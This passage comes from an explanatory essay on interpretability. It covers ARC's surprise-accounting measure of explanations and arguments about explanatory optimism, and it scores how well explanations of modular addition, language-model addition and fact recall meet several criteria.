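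ARC judges a heuristic explanation by how many bits of surprise it removes. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 bit | About 106 bits | About 107 bits |
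| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and an OR joins them | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last explanation removes all the remaining surprise, because any statement is either true or false. Suppose someone instead said that the circuit has a built-in tendency to output "true" for all 256 inputs. That would also remove the surprise from the outputs, but only by moving all 256 bits into the tendency itself. Surprise accounting therefore gives a numerical reason to reject a dormitive virtue as an explanation.

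It also offers a reply to the worry about facts, because ARC holds that a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. For fact recall, this would mean accepting a long list of stored facts if they can't be compressed, while still asking for a short account of how the model finds the right one.

Competence at addition is different because it extends to sums the model has never seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can succeed on new cases only by exploiting regularities, and that regularities allow a shorter description. They also propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They present it as a conjecture and accept that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it.

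The argument supports only a weaker claim than the principle. Success on new sums shows that some description is shorter than a list of all the answers, but the network's own weights are already such a description. It doesn't follow that a much shorter description than the weights exists, or that people could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves make a similar point when they note that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

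A more practical reply is to build models that are easier to explain. The penalty in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* changes only the tool that describes the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* also considers designing and modifying the models themselves so that researchers can check claims about them more easily. This could produce well-understood models, but an explanation of a modified model may not apply to the original.

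### Scoring three abilities

The explanations of modular addition, addition in language models and fact recall meet the requirements to very different degrees. The scores below are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range. For fact recall, saying "this block stores the tower's location" is close to naming the ability, but the proposal that the block takes a name as a key and returns a value describes a simpler operation. A language model's training text helps to explain which facts it can recall, but not why it would store them in particular layers.

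| Requirement | Modular addition | Language-model addition | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent description | Mostly: the steps combine coordinates and compare candidates, though researchers dispute one step in the middle | Partly: many neurons respond to simple patterns, but how they combine two numbers is unclear | Partly: a name acts as a key that retrieves a value, but the location of particular facts is uncertain |
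| Derivation | Mostly: the right answer follows from the algorithm, but the proof for real pizza networks covers only one layer | No: researchers measure how often the models succeed and can't yet derive it from the parts | No: nobody has derived which facts a model will recall or how many |
| Prediction | Yes: the accounts predict blind spots and particular wrong answers | Partly: the helix fits errors of exactly 10, and switching off heuristics mainly harms the expected problems | Partly: edits carry over to reworded questions but usually fail when a question combines several facts |
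| Origin | Partly: weight decay and margins explain much in simplified networks, but not everything about the trained ones | No: researchers have watched heuristics develop gradually but have not explained why these ones form | Partly: the training text explains which facts are available, but not how the model stores them |
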